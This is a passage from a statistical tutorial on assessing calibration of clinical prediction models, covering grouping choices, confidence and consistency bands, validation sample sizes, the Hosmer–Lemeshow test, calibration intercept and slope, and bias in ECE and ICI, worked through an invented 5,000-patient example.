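The type of group matters as well as the number. Xenopoulos and colleagues plotted a model that looked well calibrated with equal-count groups but miscalibrated between predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width groups. Neither plot is necessarily wrong. If few predictions fall in that range, equal-count groups combine them with neighbouring predictions, while equal-width groups show them separately but with more noise.

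The cancellation effect also distorts summary numbers calculated from the groups. Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration error of an image classifier on 25,000 images, using different numbers of equal-count groups. With 15 groups, a common choice in machine learning, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice that.

More groups do not always bring the estimate closer to the truth, however, because chance gaps between predicted and observed rates also add to the total. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data with a known true error, modeled on the output of ten image classifiers. Estimates from grouped data could be too low or too high, and the best number of groups grew with the sample size. Equal-count groups gave estimates consistently closer to the truth than equal-width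 groups did, especially when most predictions were bunched at one end of the scale. Medical risk models have the same problem, although their predictions bunch near 0% rather than near 100% as image classifiers' do.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the number of groups. The analyst starts with two equal-count groups and adds one at a time, stopping just before the observed rate in any group falls below the rate in the group to its left. The true event rate should rise with a sensible model's predictions, so a reversal is probably noise. In the invented data, ten groups show no reversal, but 20 might. The lowest decile has only one event, and if that event is in the lower half of the decile, the observed rate falls from 0.4% in the lower half to 0% in the upper half.

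In their study, the choice affected which correction method they picked. They used grouped error to pick the best of three methods for correcting each of the ten classifiers, and compared these picks with those based on their best estimate of the true error. The picks matched for three classifiers with the standard grouped estimate and for seven with the new rule. Still, no single default has emerged. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) concludes that no default is optimal, because the balance between hidden error and noise differs between settings.

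### Fixing the scheme in advance

Several schemes are defensible, so an analyst can try them all and pick the one that makes the model look best. Riley and colleagues warn that researchers can manipulate a grouped plot by changing the number of groups. The best protection is to specify the number of groups, the rule for the edges and the treatment of ties in the analysis plan before anyone sees the outcomes. Ten equal-count groups is a reasonable default for a few thousand patients with a few hundred events, mainly because readers know it and can compare it with other studies. With 50 events, four or five groups would be more sensible.

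A second grouping scheme, also chosen in advance, should cover what the first one misses. In the invented data, the first scheme misses variation within the top group, which could be split into five groups of 100 patients with an average of 25 expected events each. If doctors treat at a predicted risk of 20%, a group centred on that threshold would test calibration there more directly. When the two schemes disagree about a range of risk, the paper should include both plots and report that the data do not establish whether the model is calibrated in that range.

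The table of counts should cover both schemes and give the edges of every group. Xenopoulos and colleagues point out that two diagrams can look identical even when the models' overall calibration errors differ greatly, because the diagrams usually do not show how many predictions each point represents.

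## Judging noise when events are few

Each point on a calibration plot is an estimate from a sample, and a new sample of patients would put it somewhere else. The usual measure of how far it would typically move is the standard error. For a group of n patients, of whom O had the event, the observed event rate is ō = O/n, and its standard error as a fraction of the rate itself is

√((1 − ō) / O).

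When the event is uncommon, 1 − ō is close to 1, so the standard error as a fraction of the observed rate ō is roughly 1/√O, where O is the number of events, and the number of patients hardly matters. With 95 events, the standard error is 9% of the rate among 500 patients and 10% among 5,000.

Decile groups have equal numbers of patients but very unequal numbers of events, from 1 to 95 in the invented table.

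### An interval for each group

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For an event rate, a good choice is the interval that the American statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. It contains every rate r that is compatible with the data, in the sense that the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of r, with the standard error calculated as if r were true. Solving for r gives the two limits:

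(ō + z²/2n ± z √(ō(1 − ō)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the ten groups of the invented table, the limits are:

| Group | Mean predicted risk | Observed events | Observed event rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% to 1.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4 | 0.8% | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 6 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| 4 | 2% | 9 | 1.8% | 0.9% to 3.4% |
| 5 | 3% | 12 | 2.4% | 1.4% to 4.1% |
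| 6 | 4% | 17 | 3.4% | 2.1% to 5.4% |
| 7 | 5% | 21 | 4.2% | 2.8% to 6.3% |
| 8 | 7% | 29 | 5.8% | 4.1% to 8.2% |
| 9 | 11% | 46 | 9.2% | 7.0% to 12.1% |
| 10 | 25% | 95 | 19.0% | 15.8% to 22.7% |

The upper limit is about 30 times the lower limit for group 1, but 1.4 times for group 10. On ordinary axes, group 1 looks more precise because its bar is the shortest (1.1 percentage points, against 6.9 for group 10).

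Only the interval for group 10 excludes the predicted risk, but the overprediction extends beyond that group. The other nine groups each have too few events to show it alone. Together they had 145 events when the model predicted 175, an O:E ratio of 0.83 with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.97. All ten points are also below the diagonal, which would happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples if the model were well calibrated.

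An interval that contains the ideal value can therefore be weak evidence of good calibration. Park and colleagues drew Wilson intervals on their four-group plots of response to breast cancer treatment. In HER2-positive tumours, they report a calibration slope of 0.75 (95% interval 0.47 to 1.04). They describe their slopes as not significantly different from 1 and consistent with appropriately spread predictions. For this subtype, the data are just as consistent with a slope of 0.5, which would mean the predictions were far too extreme.

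### Groups with no events

Many programs and textbooks use a simpler interval, ō ± 1.96 √(ō(1 − ō)/n). In group 10 it gives 15.6% to 22.4%, almost the same as Wilson's. In group 1 it gives −0.2% to 0.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. If the group had no events, the formula would give 0% to 0%, even though 500 patients without an event can't prove that the risk is zero. The simple interval relies on a normal approximation, which needs enough expected events and non-events in each group, as Ebrahim (2026) notes in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*.

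Bootstrapping, which redraws patients from the dataset with replacement and recalculates the rate each time, has the same defect. If none of 500 patients had an event, every redrawn sample will also have an event rate of zero.

The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for the event rate in a group with no events. If the true rate is r, the probability of no events in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 0 events in 500 patients, the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. Wilson's interval gives 0.76% because it is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, instead of 5%.

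Group 1 of the invented table has a predicted risk of 0.5%, which is below both of these upper limits, so even a count of zero would not have shown overprediction. A well-calibrated model would produce no events there in about 8% of samples. The group would need about 770 patients for zero events to give an upper Wilson limit below 0.5%. An analyst can calculate this sample size before the study begins and merge the lowest groups.

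### Ten intervals at once

A 95% interval misses the true value about once in 20 times, and a decile plot has ten of them. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the groups are independent, the probability that at least one interval misses its predicted risk is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

About 40% of perfectly calibrated models would have at least one "significant" group out of ten, and about 9% would have two or more. With 20 groups, 64% would have at least one.

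The simplest correction is to widen the intervals. Using 99.5% intervals for the ten groups keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. In the invented table, the interval for group 10 becomes 14.6% to 24.4%, which still excludes 25%, so the overprediction is unlikely to be a chance result of checking ten groups. But wider intervals make real errors harder to detect in the other nine. If one interval in a paper's plot narrowly misses the diagonal, in a range of risk that nobody singled out beforehand, the miss deserves little attention.

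### Consistency bands

Confidence intervals show how uncertain each observed rate is. A consistency band instead shows where the points would usually fall if the model were perfectly calibrated. Bröcker and Smith introduced the method for weather forecasts, with a vertical bar for each group. An R function documented as *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts* implements it in these steps:

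1. Draw as many predicted risks as there are patients, at random and with replacement, from the model's own predictions.
2. Simulate an outcome for each one. A simulated patient with a predicted risk of 7% has the event with probability 7%.
3. Sort the simulated patients into the original groups and calculate the event rate in each.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times (the default is 500).
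5. For each group, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated rates and draw a bar between them.

The simulated outcomes come from the predicted risks, so simulated points depart from the diagonal only because of chance and the grouping. The function uses ten equal-width groups by default, but an analyst can instead supply a list of edges made up of the decile boundaries, 0 and 1. With 500 repetitions, only about 12 simulated plots lie beyond each end of a bar, so several thousand would give steadier limits with little extra computing time.

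In the invented data, the bar for group 10 would run from about 21% to 29%, since 106 to 144 events is the normal range for 500 patients with an average risk of 25%. The observed rate of 19% is below the bar. The bar for group 1 would run from 0% to 1.2%, or 0 to 6 events, so no point could fall below it.

Dimitriadis and colleagues liken consistency bands to a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. Confidence bands surround the estimated curve and show which true event rates are plausible. Both usually lead to the same conclusion about whether a point is too far from the diagonal, but only confidence bands estimate the size of the error. The confidence interval for group 10 implies that the model overpredicts by between 2 and 9 percentage points, which helps in deciding whether the error matters to patients. Consistency bands require only the predicted risks, so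 an analyst can draw them before knowing any outcomes and see what size of error the study could detect.

Both kinds of band usually apply to one position at a time, so a decile plot with 95% consistency bars has the same 40% chance that at least one decile falls outside its bar even when the model is calibrated. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses the same simulations to test the whole plot at once. The analyst calculates one measure of total miscalibration for the real data and for each simulated dataset. If the real value is at least as large as r of m simulated values, the p-value is 1 − r/(m + 1). For example, r = 989 and m = 999 give p = 0.011.

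The simulation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, use wind power forecasts to show why this matters. Wind speeds in consecutive hours are similar, so 1,000 consecutive hours contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones, and even perfect forecasts stray further from the diagonal than the standard bars allow. Their resampling method, which preserves the correlation, gave bars with much more accurate coverage in simulations. The same problem arises when a hospital model updates each patient's risk every hour, because one patient who deteriorates can contribute dozens of events to the plot. Counting patients with an event instead of predictions with an event gives a better idea of the precision.

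### How many events a validation study needs

For years the standard advice was to validate a risk model on at least 100 events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested this advice on the records of more than two million British patients. They drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events, and measured how six models for heart disease and diabetes performed in each sample. They recommended a minimum of 100 events and ideally 200 or more. With 10 or fewer, the calibration curves were of little use. In the full data, QRISK2 overpredicted at high risks in women, and even samples with 1,000 events did not show the full extent of the overprediction.

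Published studies have often had far too few events. Collins and colleagues cite a review in which just under half of external validations had fewer than 100. One study tested a model of death after chest surgery on 155 patients, eight of whom died. Another had a single event and reported a c-statistic of 1.00 with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.00, which is as meaningless as the 0% to 0% interval above.

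A calibration curve needs more data than an overall measure of calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues repeat a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. This minimum is the same for every model, but Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread, so 100 events and 100 non-events do not always give precise results.

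Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replace the rules with calculations that start from the precision the researchers want. The one for the O:E ratio is short enough to do by hand. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

SE = √((1 − rate) / O),

which is the same expression as the relative standard error at the start of this section. The number of events O is the number of patients N multiplied by the event rate, so

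N = (1 − rate) / (rate × SE²).

Suppose the researchers want a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 when the true ratio is 1. This requires an SE of 0.051, since exp(±1.96 × 0.051) gives 0.905 and 1.105. At a 6% event rate, N = 0.94 / (0.06 × 0.051²) ≈ 6,024 patients, with about 361 events. The answers for other event rates are:

| Event rate | Patients needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 193 |
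| 10% | 3,461 | 346 |
| 6% | 6,024 | 361 |
| 1% | about 38,000 | 381 |

From a 10% event rate to a 1% rate, the number of patients rises elevenfold but the number of events by only a tenth.

The required sample size depends heavily on the target precision, which is a judgement. Riley and colleagues point out that at a 10% event rate, an interval of 0.9 to 1.1 corresponds to an error of only one percentage point. Accepting 0.71 to 1.41, which allows the true rate to be about four points too high, reduces the requirement from 3,461 patients and 346 events to 294 patients and 29 events. An error of four points might be tolerable for a model used to plan hospital staffing, but hardly for one used to decide who gets a drug at a 10% threshold.

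The formula also shows why precise decile points are impractical for low-risk patients. To estimate the O:E ratio to within about 10% in a decile with a predicted risk of 0.5%, a study would need about 76,500 patients in that decile, or 765,000 across all ten deciles.

Researchers also calculate the sample size needed for other performance measures and use the largest result. Riley and colleagues expect the calibration slope to need the largest sample in many studies. In their 2021 example, a model of mechanical heart valve failure with an event rate of 1.8%, estimating the slope required 9,835 patients and 177 events. Estimating the slope depends on the spread of predicted risks, so it takes more data when those risks are similar.

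Even a precise slope does not guarantee a precise curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend simulating 100 or 200 validation studies of the planned size, under the assumption that the model is well calibrated, and drawing all their calibration curves on one graph. This amounts to a consistency band drawn before the study. They did it for a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, an outcome with a 43% event rate. The curves differed from one simulated study to another by these amounts over most of the risk range:

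| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

Even with a model that was perfect by construction, a sample of 100 patients could show an observed risk anywhere from 0% to 30% among people with a predicted risk below 5%. Riley and colleagues chose a sample of 949 patients because more than doubling it would have narrowed the spread only slightly. They advise that, at a minimum, calibration curves should be stable around the thresholds at which doctors make decisions.

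All these calculations need a guess at the event rate and the model's performance, which the study is meant to find out. In the invented data, analysts who took the model's average predicted risk of 6% as the event rate would recruit 6,024 patients. At the real rate of 4.8%, they would get about 289 events instead of the expected 361, and would have needed about 7,600 patients to reach their target.

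Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, build this uncertainty into the calculation. They describe the plausible values of the event rate and the performance measures with probability distributions, simulate many possible studies, and examine the range of interval widths. Researchers can then choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance of meeting the target, instead of one that meets it on average. The method can also base the sample size on the decision the model has to support. In their covid-19 example, this approach required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. That result supports smaller studies only when the sole question is whether to use the model at a given threshold, because a doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 12%" still needs the 12%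 to be right. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) simplifies the calculation for the c-statistic but leaves the calibration formulas unchanged.

### When there are too few events

Many researchers cannot recruit more patients because they are using an existing dataset. In their 2024 article, Riley and colleagues advise such researchers to calculate the precision they can expect from the dataset before obtaining it. If the precision is poor, adding records from other hospitals or studies may help.

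If the data still contain few events, merging groups is the obvious first step. In the invented table, the five lowest groups together have 32 events among 2,500 patients, a rate of 1.3% with an interval of 0.9% to 1.8%. The upper limit is now twice the lower limit instead of 30 times, and the predicted risk of 1.6% is still inside the interval. The rule for merging belongs in the analysis plan with the other grouping choices.

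With about 50 events, even a few groups provide little information, and the data can support at most an overall measure. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope in small datasets. The sample size calculations suggest that the slope is the less precise of the two, so its confidence interval may be too wide to interpret. The O:E ratio is also imprecise. At a 6% event rate, 50 events would give a well-calibrated model an interval of about 0.76 to 1.31, so a model that overpredicts as much as the invented one could easily appear well calibrated.

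With eight deaths, as in the chest surgery study, the interval for a ratio of 1 would run from about 0.5 to 2, so the model could be predicting twice as many deaths as occur, or half as many. The study has too few deaths to show whether the model is calibrated, and a calibration plot of its data would encourage readers to interpret noise.

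## Tests and single-number summaries of miscalibration

A decile plot shows ten gaps between predicted and observed risk, which authors usually reduce to one or two numbers for a table or an abstract. Some are p-values, which indicate how easily chance could produce gaps that large. Others, such as the calibration slope, measure the size or pattern of the miscalibration.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

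The Hosmer–Lemeshow test uses the same counts as the decile plot. If a model is calibrated, the number of events O in a group of n patients varies around the expected number E with a variance of about E(1 − E/n), as in a binomial distribution. Dividing the gap O − E by the square root of that variance gives a value that behaves roughly like a draw from a standard normal distribution. The test squares these values and adds them across the groups:

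HL = Σ (O − E)² / [E(1 − E/n)]

The formula also accounts for patients without the event. An ordinary chi-squared test adds (O − E)²/E for the events and (O − E)²/(n − E) for the non-events, and these two fractions sum to the expression above. For group 10 of the invented table, they are 900/125 = 7.2 and 900/375 = 2.4, which sum to 9.6.

| Group | Expected events | Observed events | Gap | E(1 − E/n) | Contribution |
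|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.49 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4.95 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6 | −1.5 | 7.39 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 9.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | −3 | 14.55 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 20 | 17 | −3 | 19.20 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 25 | 21 | −4 | 23.75 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 35 | 29 | −6 | 32.55 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 55 | 46 | −9 | 48.95 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 125 | 95 | −30 | 93.75 | 9.60 |
| All | 300 | 240 | −60 | 257.4 | 15.6 |

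The p-value is the probability that a calibrated model would give a statistic of 15.6 or more, calculated from a chi-squared distribution. For G groups, the distribution has G − 2 degrees of freedom when the test uses the data the model was fitted to, a rule that Hosmer and Lemeshow established by simulation. The number is lower than G because fitting pulls the expected counts towards the observed ones. In new patients, whose data were not used for fitting, there are G degrees of freedom.

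The invented patients were not in the development data, so the test should use 10 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. With 8 degrees of freedom, p would be about 0.048. Software written for model fitting usually subtracts two degrees of freedom, so an analyst who runs it on external data without checking could wrongly report a significant result.

### Why the test misses a consistent error

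A much simpler test gives a clear answer on the same invented data. The model expected 300 events and 240 occurred. The variance of the total is about 257, so its standard deviation is about 16, and

z = (240 − 300) / 16.0 ≈ −3.7.

A calibrated model would miss by that much in either direction about twice in 10,000 samples.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow result is weaker because squaring removes the sign of each gap. If the model had underpredicted in the odd-numbered groups by as much as it now overpredicts, the observed counts would be 4, 4, 9, 9, 18, 17, 29, 29, 64 and 95, and the statistic would still be 15.6. That pattern is much less worrying than ten gaps in the same direction, because the total would be 278 events, only 1.4 standard deviations below the expected 300.

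Each group of a calibrated model contributes about 1 to the statistic on average. In the invented example, the first nine groups together contribute 6.0, less than the 9 expected by chance, so the test does not distinguish their steady overprediction from noise. With 10 degrees of freedom, the statistic has to exceed 18.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The squared z for the total is 14 and has to exceed only 3.8, because it tests for one particular kind of error.

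The Hosmer–Lemeshow test responds to many patterns of error, so it is not very sensitive to any one of them. The test that compares total observed and expected events can miss errors in opposite directions because they cancel, as they do in the O:E ratio.

### Groups, software and sample size

The p-value depends on the number of groups. Merging neighbouring deciles of the invented table into five groups of 1,000 lowers the statistic to 14.3, but with 5 degrees of freedom p falls from 0.11 to 0.014. With two groups of 2,500, p is 0.001. Merging lowers p here only because all the gaps have the same sign, so none cancel.

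The decile statistic can vary with the software even when the number of groups stays the same. In 1997 Hosmer and colleagues compared the statistic from six packages. The results, which Ebrahim reprints, ran from 11.83 (p = 0.159) in SAS to 18.11 (p = 0.020) in BMDP's logistic regression program. Only the BMDP result had a p-value below 0.05. The packages used different rules for placing the cuts between groups, so the conclusion about fit could depend on the package used.

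The largest influence is the sample size. If the invented model made exactly the same proportional errors in samples of different sizes, the statistic would grow in step with the number of patients:

| Patients | Events | O:E ratio | Statistic | p (10 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 120 | 0.80 | 7.8 | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 240 | 0.80 | 15.6 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 480 | 0.80 | 31.3 | 0.0005 |

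All three rows describe the same model, which predicts 25% more events than occur. In a very large study, even a trivial error becomes statistically significant. With a million similar patients, a model that overestimated every risk by a relative 2% (6% predicted against 5.9% observed) would typically have a statistic of about 38 and a p-value well below 0.001.

Statisticians have proposed several changes to the test. Pigeon and Heyse changed the denominator, because E(1 − E/n) overstates the variance when patients in a group have different predicted risks. If the top group in the invented example had the mix of risks used earlier (200 patients at 15%, 100 at 20%, 100 at 25% and 100 at 50%), the correct variance would be 85, not 94, so the statistic would rise to 16.6 and p would fall to 0.08. Xie and colleagues group patients by similar characteristics instead of similar predicted risk,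 which can reveal errors that average out within a decile.

Two other changes to the test address large samples. Nattino and colleagues test a measure of misfit that does not grow with the number of patients. Lai and Liu use bootstrap samples to estimate how often the test would reject the model in a study of standard size. Both methods make results from a registry of a million patients easier to interpret, but neither helps with a sample of 200. Both also require the analyst to decide how much misfit is acceptable.

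Ebrahim compared about 30 tests of fit, including several versions of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, on simulated data with 200 to 5,000 observations. None of the Hosmer–Lemeshow versions was among the five tests that combined a correct false-alarm rate with high power. In most of the simulations, models were tested on the data used to fit them, so the ranking may not hold in external validation.

In a 2019 article for STRATOS, an international initiative that issues guidance on analyzing observational studies, Van Calster and colleagues recommended against using the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to assess calibration. They objected that it depends on artificial groups, has low power, and gives a p-value that doesn't show the type or extent of miscalibration. In the 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues called the test outdated and extended the warning to statistical tests of calibration in general.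 They consider a calibration plot with confidence intervals the key tool.

### How studies published in 2026 use the test

Many researchers still treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof of good calibration. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, studied 409 patients with cirrhosis and bleeding from swollen veins, 53 of whom died within 28 days. Their main model combined blood lactate with a score for abnormal clotting. They described its Hosmer–Lemeshow p-values of 0.291 for death, 0.373 for organ failure and 0.875 for admission to intensive care as "excellent calibration". Across ten groups, the 53 deaths averaged about five per group, and the low-risk groups must have had fewer.

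The study's results also show why a higher p-value does not mean better calibration. Lactate alone had a p-value of 0.817 for death, far above the combined model's 0.291, but this is not a reason to prefer it. The study reports 51 calibration tests (17 models for each of three outcomes), of which 12 have p-values below 0.05. One combination passed for intensive care admission with a p-value of 0.051. The main model's calibration curves are more informative because they show that observed rates were slightly below the predictions at high predicted risks.

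Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, present a model that predicts kidney injury in patients with sepsis from the first blood tests after admission. In the 1,102 patients used to build the model, the calibration test gave p = 0.106, and they concluded that calibration was good. In the 471 patients held back for validation, it gave p = 0.0024. They attributed the low p-value to the test's known sensitivity to sample size and grouping, and pointed out that the calibration curve looked acceptable and that the model had a higher net benefit than treating everybody or nobody.

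Sensitivity to sample size cannot explain this result, because the test rejects a model more readily in larger samples and the validation group was less than half the size of the training group. The better result in the training data is expected, because the model was fitted to those patients. The degrees of freedom might account for part of the difference. If the software used 8, the statistic was about 23.9, and the correct 10 would give p ≈ 0.008, which is still strong evidence of miscalibration. The net benefit doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because a miscalibrated model can still be better than treating everybody.

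There is a reasonable case for keeping some kind of test, because authors tend to find their own curves acceptable, and a p-value at least shows whether the gaps are larger than chance would easily produce. Ebrahim concludes that researchers should combine several powerful tests with careful inspection of the plot. But people who accept p = 0.106 as reassurance can also dismiss p = 0.0024 as an artefact, and then no result would count against the model. A significant result is evidence of miscalibration, though perhaps a trivial amount, and a non-significant result means little unless the study was large enough to detect an error that would matter to patients.

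### Calibration intercept and slope

The calibration intercept and slope estimate the size of the error, so they avoid many of these problems. Both come from logistic regressions in the validation data, with the outcome on one side and the model's own log-odds on the other. For a patient with predicted risk p, the log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, a risk of 20% about −1.39, and a risk of 80% about 1.39. The calibration intercept is the number a in

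ln(odds of the event) = a + L.

The analyst forces the coefficient of L to be exactly 1, so the regression can only move all the predictions up or down together. An intercept of 0 means that no shift is necessary, a negative one that the risks are too high on average, and a positive one that they are too low. The calibration slope is the number b in a second regression, which also estimates the coefficient of L:

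ln(odds of the event) = c + b × L.

A calibration slope of 1 means that the predictions have the right spread. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too moderate.

Software often prints c next to the slope, but c is not the calibration intercept. If every patient in the invented table is given their group's average risk, a ≈ −0.26 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.12), b ≈ 0.95 (0.82 to 1.08) and c ≈ −0.36. An intercept of −0.26 multiplies every patient's odds by e^−0.26 ≈ 0.77, which lowers a predicted risk of 25% to 20.5% and a risk of 1% to 0.8%. The slope is compatible with 1, so nearly all of the miscalibration is general overprediction.

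A joint test of a perfect intercept and slope, which the rms package reports, gives a statistic of about 15.4 for the invented data. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is almost the same, at 15.6, but the joint test has 2 degrees of freedom instead of 10, so its p-value is about 0.0005 instead of 0.11. The joint test concentrates on two common kinds of error, and the invented model has one of them.

In Innsbruck, the coronary artery model had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. The intercept means that, if all the predictions shifted by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the odds of a blocked artery would have to be about 35% of what the model gave, so a predicted risk of 50% would become 26%. The slope means that the model also exaggerated the differences between patients. If two patients' predicted log-odds differed by 2 (for example, risks of 50% and 88%), the model gave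 the second patient 7.4 times the odds of the first, but with a slope of 0.63 the second patient had about 3.5 times the odds. The two values can't be put into one equation because they come from different regressions. Shifting all the risks would not have repaired this model, so Van Calster and colleagues show the result of re-estimating its coefficients, which improved the calibration curve.

The intercept is harder to interpret than the O:E ratio. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an O:E ratio of 1.23, the 2024 guidance reports an intercept of 0.81, which corresponds to multiplying the predicted odds by about 2.2. Both describe the same underprediction, but a reader could easily mistake the intercept for a far larger error. The slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of the predicted risks was about right.

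The calibration slope can reveal a pattern that ten separate points are too noisy to show. Ahongjiang, Abudukaiyoumu and colleagues (2026), in *Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index*, modelled the probability that a major heart artery was at least half blocked in 160 patients, 82 of whom had such a blockage. They reported close agreement between predicted and observed risks in all ten deciles, a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value of 0.354 and an intercept of 0.02, but the slope was 1.41, with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.83.

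With an intercept near zero, a slope of 1.41 would turn a predicted risk of 20% into about 12%, and 80% into about 88%. Each decile had 16 patients, so the standard error of an observed rate near 20% is about 10 percentage points. A gap of 8 points would look like good agreement in any one decile, whereas the slope uses all 160 patients. Ahongjiang and colleagues sensibly advise against using the predicted probabilities elsewhere without recalibrating on local data, though they also describe the model as reasonably calibrated.

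The slope of 1.41 is odd, since an ordinary logistic regression has a calibration slope of exactly 1 in the data it was fitted to, and overfitting pushes the slope below 1 in other data. A reader would need to know which predictions the 1.41 was calculated from before relying on it.

A model can have a perfect calibration intercept and slope but still have a bent calibration curve, as the simulated blood-marker model does, because the intercept and slope describe only the best-fitting line on the log-odds scale.

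### Average gaps: ECE and ICI

The expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure in machine learning, is the average distance of the grouped points from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |ō_g − p̄_g|,

where n_g is the number of patients in group g, N is the total, and the vertical bars mean that the sign is dropped. In the invented table the ten gaps add up to 60 events among 5,000 patients, so the ECE is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Here it equals the difference between the average predicted risk (6%) and the overall event rate (4.8%), because all the gaps have the same direction. In the version with alternating gaps, the ECE would also be 1.2 points, although the difference in the overall rates would be only 0.44.

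ECE changes with the choice of groups. The integrated calibration index (ICI) avoids groups by using a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk, and averages its distance from the diagonal over all the patients:

ICI = (1/N) Σ |ĝ(pᵢ) − pᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i and ĝ(pᵢ) is the height of the curve at that risk. The value depends on the smoothing method instead of the grouping. Some authors also report E50 and E90, the median and the 90th percentile of the same distances.

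ECE and ICI are averages over patients, so they mostly reflect calibration at the risks that most patients have. In the invented table, the gap in the top group is 6 percentage points, five times the ECE, and it affects the people most likely to receive treatment. Neither measure shows whether the model overpredicts or underpredicts. Neither has a threshold that separates good models from bad ones, because an average error of one percentage point is small when the event rate is 40% but large when it is 0.5%.

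### Why the averages are too high

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE and an ICI above zero, because observed rates vary by chance and every gap counts as positive once the sign is dropped. If the true gap at some risk is zero and its estimate has a standard error of σ, the estimate is as likely to be above zero as below it. Its average is zero, but the average of its absolute value is

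σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

For 5,000 patients with the predicted risks in the invented table, this gives an ECE of about 0.7 percentage points for a perfectly calibrated model, so the observed 1.2 is less impressive by comparison. With 1,000 patients, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 1.6, higher than the invented model's 1.2 with 5,000.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this a folding bias, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution over onto the positive half. When the true gap is e, the average of the estimated absolute gap is

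μ(e, σ) = σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The bias is 0.8σ when the true gap is zero, about 0.17σ when the gap equals one standard error, and less than 0.02σ at two. In one of their illustrations, a true gap of 1 percentage point has an average estimate of 2.5, while a gap of 4.5 points has an average estimate of 4.7. The bias is therefore worst for the best models and the smallest studies.

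They measured it on real data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 40,830 patients with heart attacks, 7.0% of whom died within 30 days. In each of 100 repetitions they set aside 32,000 patients for validation and fitted two logistic regressions with the same seven predictors. One used all 8,830 remaining patients, and the other used only 500 of them, so that it would be poorly calibrated. They then tested both models on random samples of different sizes from the validation patients. The models did not change between sample sizes, so any trend in the average ICI came from the method of estimation. The averages, in percentage points, were as follows, with the correction described below in the last column for each model:

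| Validation patients | Well-calibrated model, raw ICI | Well-calibrated model, corrected | Poorly calibrated model, raw ICI | Poorly calibrated model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The raw ICI of the well-calibrated model fell from 0.0130 with 500 patients to 0.0044 with 32,000. A perfect model would have scored about 0.0120 with 500 patients, so almost all of the 0.0130 was noise. Because of this bias, the poorly calibrated model's ICI was only 1.5 times the well-calibrated model's with 500 patients, compared with 3.6 times with 32,000.

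### Four corrections and their limits

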